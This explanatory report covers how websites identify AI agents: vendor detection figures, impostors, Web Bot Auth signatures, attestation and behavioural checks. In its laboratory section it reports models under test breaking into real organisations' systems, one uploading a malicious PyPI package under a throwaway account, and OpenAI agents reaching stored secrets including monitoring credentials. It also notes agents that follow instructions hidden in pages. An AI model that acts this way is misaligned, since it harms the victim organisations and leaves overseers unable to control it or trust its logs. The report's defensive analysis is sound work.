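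Cequence concludes that sites should judge visitors by their behaviour and ignore the names they give. The advice is sensible, but Cequence also sells a product based on it. Compare the Cloud's *Cequence Launches Behavioural Bot Detection and Biometric Verification Built for Agentic AI* describes this product, Intent Graph, which models what each visitor does on a site. Cequence's most striking figure for the approach comes from one consumer brand, where behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million requests in 31 days, about 82% of which had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. Cequence attributes the attack to AI agents and other automated clients, while Pogorelec calls the requests unauthorised login attempts, which could equally come from simple scripts. The figure also comes without a false alarm rate, and if Cequence used the same behavioural analysis to decide which requests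 were attacks, it can't tell from that analysis how often it was wrong.

Cequence (2026) makes some general claims that are too broad, such as that AI agents "do not run browsers" and instead send requests directly. Some agents do send requests directly, but the agent in the company's own telecom case used a fleet of cloud browsers, and several of the products in the laboratory studies also used browsers.

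### What the vendors can't count

Larger surveys of live traffic show how much of it comes from AI systems, but they are poor evidence about identification. *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises DataDome's report for July to September 2026. "AI agent" traffic on DataDome's network rose 41.5% to nearly 25 billion requests. Most of these must have come from crawlers and other page-fetching programs, because agents operating browsers made only 58.2 million requests in September, their busiest month so far. That was up from 12.5 million in August, but only about 0.7% of September's total if the quarter's traffic was spread evenly. ChatGPT's cloud browser made 27.4 million of the September requests, and Muse made 19.5 million in its first nine days.

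Lagonsin reports figures for the same months from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud. Arkose classified 77.4% of AI agent sessions as legitimate. It also examined an agent called Instinct, whose concealment techniques made 96.8% of its sessions look like a medium or high risk. Arkose linked none of those sessions to an attack. A site that treated concealment as proof of bad intent would have turned away nearly all of Instinct's users.

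None of these companies has reliable labels for ordinary traffic. Unlike the FP-Agent researchers, who started every run themselves, a vendor watching a live site has to infer who the visitor is from the traffic. When Arkose calls a session legitimate, it means only that it found no sign of an attack, and nobody has confirmed the label with the person whose account the agent used.

The data also leave out successful impostors. Someone who copies an agent's name, connects from a plausible address and behaves normally will be counted in the vendor's figures as a genuine agent. If a vendor catches 1,000 impostors, the true total could be 1,010 or 10,000. A survey by Fingerprint, which sells device identification, also can't show how many impostors got through. Of 300 leaders at US financial companies, 79% reported detecting malicious bots that posed as AI assistants or search crawlers, and 95%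 were confident that they could tell the real ones from impostors, but only 45% said they had detected and stopped false traffic as it happened.

Attackers may also copy only names because they rarely need more. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a test in which ten automated visitors tried 21,491 sites and all ten got into 65.3% of them. DataDome has a commercial interest in that result, and some sites may deliberately admit bots to their public pages. Still, the result agrees with FP-Agent's small test of Cloudflare's free controls, which most of the agents got past. The vendors' reports don't describe skilled imitation, which could mean that it is rare, that attackers don't need it, or that it goes undetected.

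### How laboratories recognised their own models

In the break-ins by models under test, it is clearer who acted, because the laboratories kept records. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face analysed the break-in to its systems largely with its own AI tools and reported it to law enforcement. But it was OpenAI that disclosed whose agent was responsible.

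That disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Within a day of starting the review, it found three incidents in which Claude models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model) had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic identified the models from its own transcripts, not from traces that the victims supplied. The two organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed the intrusions, although the earliest dated from April.

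In the Mythos 5 incident, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, without anyone there knowing that a model had made it. The uploading account would have been little help to an investigator because the model had registered it with a disposable email address.

Even a laboratory's own records help only if someone searches the right ones. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which took place in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The first review had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

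Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate but similar incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet while the UK AI Security Institute was running it in tests. The institute reported the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its models broke into real systems during testing.

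Nobody tried to identify the models from the victims' traces, so these incidents don't test behavioural fingerprinting. It would probably have failed to identify at least two of the models, OpenAI's unreleased model and Anthropic's research model. Outsiders had no access to either, so no victim could have enrolled them, and the best possible answer would have been "unknown". The incidents don't test impersonation either, because none of the accounts describes a model posing as another, and Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions.

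Laboratory logs also have a weakness, because an agent able to alter them could undermine the best evidence of what it did. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the company's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

### How a signed request works

Checking a visitor's address is better than trusting its name, but the addresses of agents on users' own computers reveal little, and companies that rent out cloud browsers may serve many different agents from the same machines. Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare announced in May 2025, replaces the address with a cryptographic key. In its basic form, it works like this:

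1. The operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory on its own website.
2. Before each request, the agent's software writes a short statement. This contains the name of the site it is contacting, the location of the directory, an identifier for the key, and the times between which the signature is valid. The software signs the statement with the private key.
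3. It sends the signature and the details needed to check it in the request's headers.
4. The site, or a company such as Cloudflare on its behalf, fetches the public key, rebuilds the statement from the request, and checks the signature and the times.

If an attacker copies a signed request meant for one shop and sends it to another, the second shop rebuilds the statement with its own name in it, and the signature no longer matches. The signature also fails to match if the attacker changes the expiry time. Without the private key, the attacker can't make a new signature that passes.

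The basic signed statement doesn't cover the whole request. If it contains only the site's name and not the page address or form contents, someone who obtains the signed request could attach its signature to a different request to the same site until the signature expires. Encryption in transit makes the signed request hard to steal, and the operator can reduce the risk by signing more of the request or including a number that the site accepts only once.

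### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the statement. If the public key is in OpenAI's directory and the private key is still secret, the request came through software that OpenAI allowed to sign. That is stronger evidence than any fingerprint in the laboratory studies, because imitating the agent's behaviour doesn't help an impostor produce a signature.

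The signing key may belong to a company that only supplies the browser, though, in which case the signature reveals little about the agent. Lee's *The age of agents*, Cloudflare's August 2025 announcement of its "signed agents" programme, names four initial members: ChatGPT agent, Block's open-source agent Goose, and two companies that rent out remote browsers, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. A signature from a browser rental company identifies that company, but its customers could be running any model in any harness. Operators can use more specific keys. Cloudflare's URL Scanner, for example, runs on Cloudflare's remote browsers but has its own signature.

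If every copy of an open-source agent that runs on users' own computers includes the same private key, anyone who installs the agent can extract the key and use it to sign requests from different software. The operator can avoid this by keeping the key on a server that signs requests for the agent, but then the server needs a way to decide which copies to trust.

A signature also doesn't show whether the agent is doing what its user wants. If the agent follows instructions hidden in a page, its software will still sign the resulting requests. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) recommends that services also check whether the user's permission covers the particular action and whether the action stays within the service's own limits. For a large payment, the service could ask the user to confirm. The service's limits would also apply to agents that don't identify themselves, including those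 that act through a user's own logged-in browser.

Most agent traffic is still unsigned. Lagonsin reports that 97.7% of the sessions that Arkose classified as legitimate agents between July and September 2026 disclosed no verified identity. This figure doesn't directly measure use of Web Bot Auth, since an agent might verify its identity in other ways, and it covers only the sites of Arkose's customers. It is also hard to reconcile with DataDome's figures. ChatGPT's cloud browser made 47% of the browser agents' requests on DataDome's network in September, and ChatGPT agent was among the first to sign. Either much of ChatGPT's traffic is unsigned, or the two companies see very different visitors or count them differently. A site that refused every unsigned agent would probably turn away most of the legitimate agents it could recognise, while still admitting those that look like ordinary browsers.

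### Evidence of which model ran

Web Bot Auth doesn't identify the model even when it works correctly, but attested execution could. A processor with a built-in private key calculates a digest of the program it has loaded, and optionally of the model's weights. A digest is a short code that changes if the data change. The processor signs the digest along with a fresh random number from the checker, so an old answer can't be reused. The checker then compares the digest with the one published for the advertised model.

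This would catch a substitution that behavioural tests might miss. A small model tuned with GhostPrint can give the answers a customer expects, but its weights produce a different digest from the original model's. The developer can publish the original's digest without revealing its weights. The attested program can also create a new key inside the protected part of the processor and sign each answer with it, which connects the check to that answer.

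The customer still has to trust the processor's maker and the published digest. The check also covers only the part of the system that the processor measures. If an attested model returns an answer to a harness outside that part, the harness can change the answer before acting on it, unless the answer carries a signature that someone checks. Attestation also doesn't protect against hijacking, because an attested model can still follow an attacker's instructions.

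Signed routing records address a different weakness, which is that a customer's request may pass through a reseller and a router before it reaches the model. Each service could sign a record containing a digest of the request it received, a digest of what it passed on, and the name of the next service. An auditor can compare neighbouring records to find where they disagree. If the router recorded sending a request to an expensive model, but that model's host has no matching record, the auditor knows to start by investigating the transfer between them.

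A signature prevents a router from later denying what it claimed, but a dishonest router can still sign a false record. The next company's record may contradict the false one, though if the two companies collude, their records could agree and still be false. Combining the records with attestation at the final host would make this much harder.

Together, these measures would help a customer who buys access to a model, because the customer can require evidence from each supplier. They would help a website less, because it would receive the evidence only if the agent's operator chose to send it.

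### Watching the behaviour behind a key

Behaviour remains useful evidence after a signature check because a stolen key produces valid signatures. If the attackers in Cequence's marketplace case had stolen the agent's key, their visits would have passed the check, but hundreds of thousands of failed sign-ins would still have revealed the attack. The site could have blocked the key and told the agent's operator, which could then have removed the public key from its directory.

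A more careful thief would be harder to notice in a single session. Signatures help because they link sessions that used the same key, so the site can judge them together. Suppose a behavioural test flags 5% of an agent's genuine sessions and 40% of a thief's, the invented rates from the earlier example of an impostor that usually passes. Among 1,000 signed sessions, the site expects about 50 flags if all of them are genuine.

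| Thief's share of 1,000 signed sessions | Expected flags | Chance that a flagged session is the thief's |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 50 | 0% |
| 2% | 57 | 14% |
| 20% | 120 | 67% |

If sessions are independent, chance typically moves the count by about seven. A thief responsible for a fifth of the traffic would therefore be easy to notice, but one responsible for 2% would probably go unnoticed. Even during a large theft, a third of the flagged sessions would be genuine, so asking for confirmation before a payment makes more sense than blocking every flagged visitor.

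A site could use the same method to detect when an operator changes the model behind its agent. The key and the harness would stay the same, but the agent's pauses and choices would shift in many sessions at once. To look for this, the site could train a model classifier on the agent's earlier signed sessions, provided the key was safe at the time. The site couldn't tell from a sudden shift whether the operator had changed the model, updated the harness or lost control of its key, but the operator could usually find out from its own logs.
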